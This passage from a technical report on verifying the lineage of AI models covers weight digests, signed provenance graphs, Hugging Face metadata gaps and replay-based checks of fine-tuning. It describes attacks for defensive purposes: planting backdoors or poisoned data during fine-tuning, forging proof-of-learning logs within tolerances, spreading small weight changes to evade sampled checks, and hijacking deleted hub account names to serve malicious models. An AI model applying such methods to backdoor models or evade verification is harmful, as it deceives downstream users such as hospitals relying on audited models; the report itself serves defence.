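*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that avoids hashing the full weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, it sends and hashes a 202 MB patch instead of 15.6 GB. Each patch includes its version number, the version it applies to and a digest of the patch itself. Before applying a patch, the receiver checks that the patch arrived intact and that the receiver has the right starting version. These checks cannot detect whether the receiver's old weights were already damaged. PULSESync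 would detect that damage because it uses a digest of the updated weights.

The two systems also apply patches differently. PULSESync overwrites old values with new ones, which involves no arithmetic. AuroraRL adds the difference to the old value. This is usually exact, but rounding could affect a tiny weight that changes sign or more than doubles. Ruan and colleagues describe their reconstruction as bit-exact, but the digest of the patch would still match if it weren't.

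A small patch is good evidence of descent for a single step, but a series of small patches is much weaker evidence for a long run. A hundred patches that each replaced a different 1% of the weights could turn V0 into the unrelated model X. An auditor should therefore also compare the first and last versions in the run. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which 5 to 30% of the weights changed over longer intervals of reinforcement learning.

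### Why small changes defeat a hash tree

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* proposes keeping the digests of unchanged parts of a model and hashing only the rest. This works when whole layers stay frozen. After a reinforcement learning step, however, Ruan and colleagues found changes in almost every tensor, spread evenly through the model. Even if only 1% of the weights change, nearly all 140 GB would probably have to be hashed again.

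The following calculation is not from any of these papers. It assumes 70 billion two-byte weights, of which 1% change at random positions. A block of *k* weights then stays unchanged with probability 0.99ᵏ, and the digests take up 32 bytes per block:

| Block size | Weights per block | Chance that a block stays unchanged | Size of all block digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 524,288 | practically zero | 4.3 MB |
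| 8 KiB | 4,096 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | 547 MB |
| 512 bytes | 256 | 8% | 8.75 GB |
| 128 bytes | 64 | 53% | 35 GB |

With blocks of 1 MiB, or even the 8 KiB that Gan and Ghodsi use, every block changes, so none of the old digests can be reused. With blocks of 64 weights, about half stay unchanged, but the digests take up as much space as the whole of V3. Reusing them also saves little hashing. The changed blocks contain about 66 GB, and recomputing the tree above them means hashing roughly another 59 GB, for a total of 125 GB, compared with 140 GB for hashing the model from scratch.

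Real weight changes may not be quite random. Miahi and Belilovsky say that changed weights tend to cluster, which would leave more blocks intact. But Ruan and colleagues found that 1.85% of the weights changed in a 72-billion-parameter model, which would leave fewer blocks intact.

### Digests that can be updated

The cheapest alternative is to hash the patches instead of the weights. With Pᵢ as the patch for step *i*:

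```
Start:    D₀ = H(V0)
Update:   Dᵢ = H(Dᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Pᵢ))
```

For the 70-billion-weight model, this means hashing a patch of about 1.4 GB at each step, which takes one second at 1.4 GB per second. But the running digest identifies a history rather than a set of weights. Computing it requires V0 and every patch, so a company that has only the latest checkpoint cannot do it. The trainer could add an ordinary digest of the full weights every 50 steps, when PULSESync publishes a full checkpoint.

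PULSESync keeps the latest 100 patches and ten full checkpoints, along with any older checkpoint those patches need. The running digest of such a history would remain after the older files were deleted, but nobody could then use it to check the early steps.

A homomorphic hash seems to offer the best of both. It produces a digest of the weights themselves that the trainer can update without hashing them all again. LtHash, which Gan and Ghodsi include in their software, does this by adding up the digests of the blocks:

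```
Digest:   D = h(1 ‖ block₁) + h(2 ‖ block₂) + ... + h(m ‖ blockₘ)
Update:   D′ = D − h(j ‖ old blockⱼ) + h(j ‖ new blockⱼ)
```

The plus sign means adding digests as lists of 16-bit numbers, position by position, ignoring any carry. Each block's hash includes the block's number because a sum does not depend on order. Without the number, someone could rearrange the blocks and keep the same digest.

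The work of updating an LtHash grows with the number of changed blocks, so LtHash suits small edits. It probably loses its advantage when 1% of 70 billion weights change at random. Even if each block were a single weight, the trainer would have to hash 700 million old values and 700 million new ones. Gan and Ghodsi use BLAKE2b as the inner hash function, which processes input in 128-byte chunks and needs as much computation for a two-byte weight as for a full chunk. The 1.4 billion calls would therefore take about as much computation as hashing 179 GB.

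Gan and Ghodsi's LtHash digests also have a security problem, because they are 64 bytes long instead of the usual 2,048. Sums of hashes are vulnerable to the generalized birthday attack, which gets easier the more blocks an attacker can vary. By a rough estimate, the attack would need about 2⁴⁵ steps against a 64-byte sum, compared with 2¹²⁸ for a collision in SHA-256. An attacker could take a harmful model and make tiny changes to millions of its blocks until the sum equaled the digest of V1. The full 2,048 bytes would prevent this, but every call would produce 32 times as much output. Updating 1% of the weights one by one would then take about 40 times as much work as hashing the whole model.

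LtHash makes more sense for the "data" field of a checkpoint record, provided the digest is long enough. Developers add and remove single examples, and each edit needs only one addition or subtraction. Training usually shuffles the examples, but their order doesn't affect the sum. Gan and Ghodsi keep a running total for each data provider while the examples load, then compare the totals with the digests the providers signed.

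Rehashing all the weights on a GPU is probably the simplest solution. It takes seconds, and the receiver doesn't need any old digests.

### The same weights in different files

transparency.dev's *ML Model Signing* (2024) points out that a model is a directory of files, often several hundred gigabytes in total, in formats found only in machine learning. Suppose the auditor received V0 as 30 files and the developer later repackages it as 15 larger ones. Every weight is the same, but every file digest is different, and the new files no longer match R₀. Converting the files to another format has the same effect.

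Software also rearranges weights to run faster. AuroraRL's trainer stores the query, key and value arrays in each attention layer separately, while the machines that write answers store them as one array, "qkv_proj". When a model runs on several GPUs, each may hold only a slice of every tensor. If each GPU hashed its own slice and the software combined the hashes, the same model would have different root hashes on four GPUs and on eight.

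A canonical digest avoids this by hashing the tensors in an agreed form, however the files store them:

```
1.  Undo any splitting or merging, and give each tensor its standard name.
2.  For each tensor, compute H(name ‖ number type ‖ shape ‖ values in a fixed order),
    with the length of each part marked.
3.  Sort these digests by tensor name and hash the list.
```

PULSESync does part of this by hashing the raw BF16 values in a fixed order, so different hardware gives the same digest. Its formula leaves out tensor names and shapes, which is fine within one training run because both sides already know them. Someone outside the run who checks a record needs them, because the same twelve numbers could form a 3-by-4 array or a 2-by-6 one.

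Anyone could use a canonical digest in R₀ to confirm that the 15 repackaged files contain the audited weights, but someone would first have to publish the standard names and the rules for undoing each rearrangement. Quantization would still change the digest because it changes the weights' values, which sometimes changes the model's behavior.

A checkpoint record needs both a signed list of files and a canonical digest. The canonical digest covers only the tensors, so it would not have detected the trojan on Hugging Face. The receiver checks the file digests before opening any file, then uses the canonical digest to compare the loaded weights with those in earlier records.

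## Pipelines with many signers, branches and merges

A model on a public hub often passes through the hands of people who have never dealt with each other. Suppose the developer publishes V0 after the audit. A fine-tuning firm makes V1 from it, a volunteer quantizes V1, a hub hosts the result, and a hospital runs it. CoSAI treats anyone who derives one model from another as both a consumer and a producer, who should verify the signature on the old model and put a new signature on the new one. But each party knows only a small part of the history:

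| Party | What it can sign from its own knowledge | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It trained V0 | The honesty of its data suppliers |
| Fine-tuning firm | It trained V1, starting from a file with the digest H(V0) | How the developer made V0 |
| Quantizer | It converted a file with the digest H(V1) | How the firm made V1 |
| Hub | It received these bytes from this account on this date | Who controls the account, and the model's whole history |
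| Hospital | It loaded this file | Everything before that |

### From a chain to a graph

Models also branch and merge. Suppose a second firm fine-tunes V0 for programming and calls the result C. A hobbyist then blends V1 and C into a merged model M and quantizes M into Q:

```
        ┌──> V1 (safety) ───────┐
V0 ─────┤                       ├──> M (merged) ──> Q (quantized)
        └──> C (programming) ───┘
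```

The record for M needs two "previous" digests, so the records now form a graph. Hash links cannot form a cycle, because a record can only contain the digest of a record that already exists. With links by name, two records could each list the other's model as a parent.

The check has to follow every link:

```
Check(R):
  the signature on R must verify with a key accepted for that change
  if R names no parent, R must be an auditor's record
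  for each parent record P that R names:
      H(P) must equal the digest in R
      the time in P must not be later than in R
      Check(P)
```

The rule that each version number must be one higher than the last no longer works, because V1 and C could both be version 1. Each publisher needs its own counter to protect against rollback.

Finding one path back to an audited model is not enough. If the second firm had made C from the unaudited model X, the path from Q through M and V1 to V0 would still be valid, even though about half of M came from X. A tool that stopped at the first audited ancestor would approve Q.

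### What counts as descent

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) had its annotators classify a model as derived if it took another model's weights and then underwent further training, quantization or merging. Using the same architecture or code didn't count. Fine-tuned and quantized models clearly fit this working rule, but other cases are less clear.

An adapter has a base model but inherits none of its weights, so descent has to be defined for the two together. V0 with adapter L descends from V0 if the signer trained L on V0 and the operator loads L onto V0. The record needs the digests of both V0 and L, because L would also load onto V1, which has the same shape as V0. This matters for many of the models people use. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters.

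A merge has several parents. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give the formula for a common method called task arithmetic, which for this example is:

```
M = V0 + λ₁(V1 − V0) + λ₂(C − V0)
```

The hobbyist chooses λ₁ and λ₂. If both are 0.5, M is the average of V1 and C, so a weight of 0.024 in V1 and 0.018 in C becomes 0.021 in M. Anyone who has the three models, the two numbers and the software settings can repeat the merge, so it is about as easy to check as quantization. The merging method DARE discards some of the changes at random, so its record would also need the random seed.

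M descends from every model whose weights went into it, but a list of those models may reveal little about M. With λ₁ at 0.001, M would contain almost nothing of V1's safety training. The λ values can also be negative, a technique Bin Adil and Aamir describe. With λ₁ at −1 and λ₂ at 0, the merge moves every weight in the opposite direction from the safety training, yet the hobbyist could still truthfully name V1 as a parent. A merge record should therefore include the λ values. Some merges stack layers from different models instead of blending them, and their records should list the source of each layer.

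Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The student learns from the teacher's outputs and inherits no weights, unless the developer also copies some of the teacher's layers as a starting point. Tests on the weights cannot detect distillation. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) counts distillation as a parent-child relationship, while the rule in *Economies of Open Intelligence* excludes it.

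A distilled model's record should treat the outputs it learned from as training data, by including their digest and identifying the model that wrote them. This is more useful than calling the student a descendant of that model, because an auditor who examined V0 has not examined any of the student's weights. Also, much of the text developers now train on was probably written by other models, so if learning from outputs counted as descent, almost every new model would be related to almost every other.

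### Who may sign which step

If the developer skips the safety fine-tuning to save time and quantizes V0 directly, the records still link correctly and every statement in them is true. The chain only describes what the signers did, so a receiver also needs to know which steps they were supposed to perform.

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, describe a system for this. The owner of a project signs a plan, called a layout, that lists the expected steps, who may sign each one, how many signatures it needs and where its input must come from. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A layout for the original four checkpoints might contain:

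| Step | Input must match | Who may sign | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | none | Auditor | 1 |
| Fine-tune | The file the auditor tested | Contractor | 1 |
| Patch | The contractor's output | Developer | 1 |
| Quantize | The patched file | Any of three conversion firms | 2 |

If the developer skips the fine-tuning, the contractor's statement is missing and the check fails. The check also fails if someone swaps V1 on its way from the contractor to the developer. *signing is for the bad days* (2026) cites a similar real case in which an attacker modified a script from the software company Codecov after the build system had produced it. A rule that matched the distributed file to the build output would have caught the change.

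The contractor may know better than the developer which steps fine-tuning requires. For this case, the in-toto documentation describes sublayouts, in which the contractor defines and signs its own steps, such as cleaning the data and testing the result. Somebody still has to own the main layout. A developer can write one for its own product, but nobody is in charge of all the models on a public hub, and the developer of V0 can't predict who will merge it with what. The hospital could write a layout for the models it is willing to run, if it knew which steps to expect.

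SLSA, the software security framework, deals with how trustworthy the record of a single step is. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how somebody built the package | Mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates the record and signs it | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform is also hardened | Tampering during the build |

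At L2, the contractor would train V1 on somebody else's platform, and the platform would sign the record, so a contractor who started from X could no longer simply write H(V0) in it. But the platform can't detect a backdoor in the training data, and a lab that trains on its own machines would be vouching for itself. Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added a track for writing and reviewing source code, which could cover training scripts. Tan and colleagues object that SLSA largely overlooks the history of the data and how models change.

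### Two signatures are better than one, sometimes

The layout above requires two firms to quantize V2 separately and get the same file. A thief with one firm's key can't meet that requirement. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, applies the same idea to software packages. Several institutions rebuild each package from source, and a user can insist that a minimum number of them get identical results. *signing is for the bad days* suggests these independent rebuilds as a defense against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where attackers compromised the build server, which would have exposed any key on it.

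This works only for steps that different people can repeat exactly. Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced most of the quantized files they tried, once they had the missing settings. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, so two honest firms could easily end up with different weights. A company could still require two signatures on V1 to protect against a stolen key. But the second signer would only be approving a file that the first had made, and may know nothing about how the first trained the model.

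What a thief can do depends on which key they steal. For a model pipeline, the analysis by Torres-Arias and colleagues works out roughly as follows:

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a step requires | Nothing |
| Enough for a testing step | Claim that a model passed tests it never took |
| Enough for the fine-tuning step | Pass off other weights as V1 |
| The layout owner's | Replace the whole pipeline |

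The owner should keep the layout key offline. If someone steals the contractor's key, the owner publishes a new layout without it, which invalidates everything signed with that key.

That includes the contractor's honest work. The contractor can sign V1 again with a new key, but that changes R₁, so the developer has to reissue R₂ and R₃. On a public hub, hundreds of strangers may have built on V1, and many won't reissue anything. If a transparency log shows that R₁ existed before the theft, receivers can keep accepting that record while rejecting anything the key signed later. But they need to know when the theft happened, which may be hard to establish.

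Torres-Arias and colleagues assessed three real deployments of in-toto against 30 attacks on software suppliers between 2010 and 2019, and estimated that the deployments could have dealt with 83 to 100% of them. The estimates concern ordinary software and depend on assumptions about which keys each attacker would have obtained.

### What public hubs record

Very little of this exists on public hubs. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that an uploader can enter the parent's hub name in a "base_model" field, or several names for a merge. Unless the uploader specifies the relationship, the hub infers whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a quantized copy or a fine-tune. There is no category for distillation. The field contains no digest, so it doesn't identify which version of the parent the uploader used. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the field is also optional and unverified.

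Most uploaders leave the base-model field empty. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some models without a named base model were trained from scratch, so the share that omits a real parent is smaller than 70%. Where a base model is named, the name may be wrong.

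It may also be the name of a more distant ancestor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no description or one that revealed nothing useful about their origin. The rest often named only the original base model. The paper estimated from a manual check of 500 descriptions that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent, which would be about a fifth of all models. In the running example, a description of V3 that named only V0 would leave out both the fine-tuning and the patch.

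Ajibode and colleagues filled some of the gaps with classifiers that predict missing information from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. For more than half of the 317,133 language models in their sample, the makers had not stated how they derived the model. Adding the predictions roughly quadrupled the number of traceable chains, from 31,795 to 131,788. (The 75.9% expansion reported in the abstract is the new chains' share of the final total.) Such predictions are useful for finding related models, but they are weak evidence in a dispute because an uploader can edit both the tags and the configuration file.

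People who release models and people who reuse them know that this is a problem. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that undocumented base models and scattered registries were the most serious obstacles both groups faced in tracing a model's history.

### When a trusted name changes hands

A name can also come to refer to a different model. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. An attacker could then upload a harmful model under the old model's name, and any program that fetched the old model by name would get the harmful one instead.

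Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that can deploy models directly from Hugging Face. The team found models whose owners had deleted their accounts but which Google still listed as verified. It registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to the team's server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the code ran and gave the team access to the machine's environment. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names an attacker could take over.

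The takeover is especially hard to notice if the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so they keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and those requests go to the attacker's model, with no interruption that might alert users.

Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since Unit 42 reported the problem to it in February 2025. The general problem remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone. Unit 42 recommends that they specify an exact version or keep a checked copy in storage they control.

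Name reuse could also corrupt the record of descent. If a thousand models list a deleted account's model as their base, they will all seem to descend from whatever the account name's new owner uploads in its place. A digest in the "base_model" field would prevent this, because the new file wouldn't match it.

### What to do about a parent with no record

With so many gaps, a company needs a rule for parents that have no record. CoSAI does not specify one, but a simple version would be:

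```
Audited line:   every path leads to an audited model through valid records
Known file:     a parent has no valid record, but its exact file is available
Unknown:        a parent has neither

A model gets the lowest status of any parent whose weights it contains.
Only an audit of the model itself can raise its status.
```

If the second firm published C without a record, M and Q would both count as "known file". The hospital could still use Q, but it would have to run its own tests on Q and could not rely on the audit of V0. The last line of the rule stops people from passing off an unknown model as audited by merging it with an audited one.

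Tan and colleagues' admission gate, which allows, quarantines or blocks each model, could enforce such a rule. It checks the file format, verifies any signatures and in-toto statements, scans the files for malicious code and records the reasons for its decision. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the file to a safer format. A company with a sandbox can also open the model there, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to do something suspicious, such as connect to an unknown server.

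Tan and colleagues have no results yet, but they plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the more interesting result will be how many harmless models it quarantines. Quarantining every model that doesn't name a parent would hold back about 70% of the models that Jewitt and colleagues counted.

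### The least reliable signer

A graph of records is only as reliable as the least reliable signer on any path to the audited ancestor, unless somebody checks each step independently. If the fine-tuning firm lied about V1, the lie also affects M, Q and everything later made from them, even if the signers of C, M and Q were honest.

A path is sound only if none of its signers is dishonest or loses a key. If each signer independently has a 1% chance of failing in either way, a path with five signers is sound about 95% of the time, and a merged model with 20 signers among its ancestors is sound about 82% of the time.

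An independent check removes a signer from this calculation. If the hospital repeats the quantization of M and gets exactly Q, it no longer has to trust the quantizer. It can check the merge in the same way if it has V0, V1, C and the recipe. After both checks, it would have to trust only the auditor and the two firms that did the fine-tuning.

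## Checking a training step by running it again

The record for V1 contains only the contractor's word that V1 came from V0. Someone who has V0, the refusal examples and the training code can check that claim by repeating the fine-tuning. If every calculation comes out exactly as before, the result will hash to H(V1). If the contractor had started from a different model or added an undeclared example, the two digests would almost certainly differ.

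Repeating the training takes more than the files a developer normally keeps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must hold for training to resume from it exactly: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the current positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. The popular AdamW optimizer keeps two averages per weight. A checkpoint for an adapter is far smaller, but if the contractor trains all 70 billion weights and stores each weight and average in 32 bits, one checkpoint takes 840 GB, six times as much as V1.

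Repeating the whole job also takes about as much compute as doing it the first time. Most schemes therefore save checkpoints and let a verifier repeat only some of the segments between them.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a scheme, partly so that the owner of a stolen model could show who had trained it. The trainer logs the weights at regular intervals (say, every 100 steps), the examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the log for the verifier and signs it. The verifier works as follows:

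```
For each pass through the training data:
  rank the segments by how far the weights moved
  for each of the Q largest:
      load the logged weights from the start of the segment
      check the hashes of the examples
      repeat the steps, giving weights W′
      accept if the distance between W′ and the logged W is at most δ
```

The tolerance δ must be larger than the small differences between machines' results but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. Jia and colleagues checked the largest steps because honest steps tend to be small, whereas a forger who assembles a log from pieces usually leaves a large jump somewhere.

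If a log starts from random weights, those weights have to pass a statistical test of randomness. If it starts from an existing model, that model needs a valid log too, an arrangement Jia and colleagues call a chain of trust. For V1, the auditor's record already fixes the starting point, so the contractor needs to log only its own work.

### Forgeries that fit within the tolerance

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Later the same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported forgeries that took significantly less.

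Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those forgeries depended on loose settings, which a verifier could tighten. They then built forgeries that took less computation and worked across different settings. One weakness was the fixed tolerance, δ. Numerical noise varies during training, so a δ wide enough for the noisiest steps can let false steps pass elsewhere. The other weakness was the predictable choice of segments. A forger who knows that the verifier will check the largest movements can make those genuine and falsify the rest.

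Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by scaling the tolerance to each update. The verifier accepts a segment only if the difference between the logged and repeated updates is smaller than either update. This stopped every attack known at the time, but two updates of equal length can still pass when they point almost 60 degrees apart. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works.

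If the verifier chooses segments at random after the trainer has committed to its log, the trainer can't predict which ones will be checked. Removing the tolerance for numerical differences is harder, because the verifier then has to reproduce the trainer's results bit for bit.

### Why two GPUs give different bits

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits:

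```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU and still got different weights. The differences grew as training went on.

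*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes further causes. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed can produce different random numbers on different platforms.

The simplest solution is to give the verifier the same type of GPU and the same software, with settings that force a repeatable order of operations. Xia and colleagues used this method to reproduce 2,100 steps exactly.

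Srivastava and colleagues let the trainer and verifier use different hardware. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds each layer's results to 32. Two GPUs nearly always round to the same number, but a value close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers may round up on one and down on the other. The trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds values near the midpoint the same way. In a test on GPT-2, an early language model, the verifier needed about 20 corrections per step.

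A dishonest trainer could choose the directions to its advantage. With *n* close calls, it can pick from up to 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every candidate must still come from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of operations on all hardware. Its software library, RepOps, calculates the entries of a matrix in parallel but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order.

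| Method | Largest language model tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hardware (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | 13 to 50% more time for a 7-billion-weight model |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 20 to 40% more time for the trainer, and about 20 MB of records per step for GPT-2 |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion | 126% more time for training an adapter |

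Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion weights from scratch on 48 GPUs. They also fixed the order of the data and the way the GPUs combined their results, so anyone can repeat a step on a single computer, even one with a different kind of processor. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software.

Their throughput figures imply that one of those GPUs would need about 15 minutes to repeat one step and two and a half years to repeat the whole run. They therefore want many volunteers to certify a few steps each. Anyone who relies on the combined result has to trust the volunteers or have several of them check every step.

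Even a perfect replay would reproduce any backdoor hidden in the contractor's declared examples.

### Settling a dispute by narrowing it down

Suppose the developer pays a second firm to repeat the fine-tuning, and the two firms arrive at different digests. An auditor without the computing power to train a model can still find out which firm is wrong. In the protocol that Arun and colleagues propose, each firm first sends the digests of 20 checkpoints spread over the job. For a job of 8,000 steps, the search then goes like this:

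1. The auditor finds the first checkpoint on which the firms disagree. The error lies in the 400 steps before it.
2. Both firms repeat those 400 steps and send 20 more digests, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps.
3. They repeat those 20 steps and send a digest for each, which identifies the first disputed step.
4. For that step, they send digests of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The auditor finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if they gave it the same inputs, runs it.

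Each firm repeats about 5% of its work, and the auditor runs at most one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Srivastava and colleagues do a similar search by halving, which would take about 13 rounds here.

This method catches even a single false step anywhere in the job if at least one firm is honest. However, the developer pays for the whole job twice, and if the firms collude, no dispute arises and a false step can go undetected.

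The firms also need identical bits. *TAO* (2025) avoids this requirement by allowing a calibrated error for each operation. The final check compares the error in the disputed operation with a theoretical limit on rounding error. Where that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes using errors measured in practice. This brings back a tolerance, but it covers one operation instead of hundreds of training steps.

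### Cutting the job into blocks

A company that fine-tunes a proprietary model through a cloud service may never see the weights, so it can't hand them to a second firm. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a scheme called AFTUNE for this case. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and repeats selected pieces later inside trusted hardware, which reports only whether they passed. The trusted hardware in their tests had 16 GB of memory, too little for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the job by layer as well as by step:

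```
               layers 1–4    layers 5–8    layers 9–12
steps 1–8          A             B              C
steps 9–16         D             E              F
```

For every step, the provider records the activations passed forward and the gradients passed back between neighboring groups of layers. It also records the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block, though it can save storage by keeping fewer copies and recomputing the rest. It sends digests of all these records to the customer, preferably for the whole job before the customer reveals which blocks it will check.

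To check block E, the trusted hardware loads E's starting weights and boundary values and compares them with the digests. It then repeats the eight steps for layers 5 to 8. The results have to match the recorded ones only within a small tolerance, because the trusted processor and the GPU round differently.

The provider computed all the digests itself, so a match alone proves little. But each boundary belongs to two blocks:

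- E's incoming activations are D's outgoing ones.
- E's incoming gradients are F's outgoing ones.
- E's starting weights are B's final weights.

If the provider gives E false starting weights, they won't match the digest of B's final weights. The provider can falsify that digest too, but then a replay of B will fail. Any lie about the calculation must therefore be in some block, and checking that block can reveal it. The links lead back to the customer's own data and the base model.

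The provider has to publish the base model's digest before it signs a contract. Otherwise it could wait until it knew the customer, plant a backdoor in the base model for that customer, and fine-tune honestly from there. Every block would pass because every calculation would be correct. Publishing first doesn't rule out a backdoor aimed at all customers, which the audit of V0 would have to find. The auditor's record could serve as the published digest if it listed a digest for each layer, since a block contains only a few layers.

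Jin and colleagues measured these costs for fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 2,048 examples, which took 63 seconds without AFTUNE:

| Block size | Extra training time | Stored data | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

Checking adds far more overhead than recording, which adds fairly little. With the middle setting, the job has roughly 130 blocks, so checking them all in sequence would take about 1.7 hours, around 100 times as long as the training. Several machines can share the work, but most customers would check only a sample.

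With the same setting, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the provider alters a tenth of the weights at one point in training, checking half of the blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it.

They also report a 97.8% chance of catching a provider that poisoned a tenth of the data, by checking "10%" of blocks, all chosen from those that read the data. The 10% seems to refer to all the blocks in the job, which would mean checking about 14 of the roughly 17 blocks that read data. If the poisoned examples filled two blocks, checking a tenth of the data-reading blocks would catch the poisoning only about a fifth of the time.

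The tolerance remains a possible weakness. In their tests, a successful attack on the weights had to change them by far more than normal rounding differences, but those attacks made the whole change at once. An attacker might instead nudge the weights in the same direction in hundreds of blocks, staying within the tolerance each time. Xia and colleagues require identical bits for this reason.

### The chance of missing a false segment

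Suppose a job has *n* segments, a fraction *f* of them is false, and a verifier checks *k* at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of missing every false segment is about:

```
(1 − f)ᵏ
```

The exact figure is slightly lower because the verifier never checks the same segment twice. If only one segment is false, the chance of missing it is 1 − k/n.

With blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, fine-tuning the Llama model on 80,000 examples would produce about 5,000 blocks. The chances of missing every false one are:

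| False blocks | 50 checked (1%) | 250 checked (5%) | 2,500 checked (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 50 (1%) | 60% | 8% | practically zero |
| 500 (10%) | 0.5% | practically zero | practically zero |

To catch a single false block 95% of the time, the customer would have to check 4,750 of the 5,000.

Sampling works well against a provider that cheats to save money, because skipping only a few steps saves almost nothing. Jin and colleagues add that getting caught once would destroy a provider's reputation. But an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may need very few false blocks. Jin and colleagues tested two known backdoor methods that altered four neighboring layers, which fit into two blocks. Checking those blocks exposed both attacks, but a customer who checked 5% of the blocks at random would miss both false blocks about 90% of the time. All later blocks would pass,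 since the provider could compute them correctly from the altered weights.

A verifier with the checkpoints can choose segments to rerun more effectively by measuring how much the weights change in each one, which doesn't require repeating any training. If the contractor swaps V1 for an unrelated model in a single segment, the weights will jump. To hide the jump, the contractor would have to spread the change over many ordinary-looking segments, which random checks are more likely to catch. A backdoor that needs only a small change could escape both the measurement and the random checks.

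Xia and colleagues combine the two approaches. The provider reports the model's error and the size of the weight change at each step, and seals these reports in a hash chain before the verifier chooses what to check. The verifier then takes 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the whole job.

Tests of this method used a 7-billion-weight model trained for 200 steps, five of them false. When the false steps used four times the agreed learning rate, the method needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting at least one, compared with 74 for random selection. When the provider skipped five updates instead, the false steps mostly looked ordinary, and in two of three runs the method needed 92 checks, more than random selection. A provider could also falsify its reports to make the false steps look normal.

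Checking only a few steps also saves less time than it seems to, because the verifier has to repeat every step from the last saved checkpoint up to the chosen one. In another test, Xia and colleagues trained a model for 100 steps in 363 seconds and selected ten steps to check. The verifier found a false report at the eighth of these, after 145 seconds and 34 repeated steps. Repeating all 100 steps in order would probably have taken about as long as the training, and would have caught every false step.

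## Checking a training step with zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware

To repeat the contractor's fine-tuning, a verifier needs the refusal examples, which the contractor may not want to share because they could contain customers' messages or be valuable. The contractor can keep them private and still offer evidence by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing anything else, or by training on trusted hardware, which isolates the computation and signs a statement of what code it ran.

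### What a zero-knowledge proof of training checks

The contractor would have to prove, roughly, that it knows a dataset with the given digest and that running the declared training program on that dataset turns the weights with digest H(V0) into the weights with digest H(V1).

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system that does this for adapters. Before training, the trainer publishes three commitments, which are short values that fix some data without revealing it:

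- a digest of the starting weights
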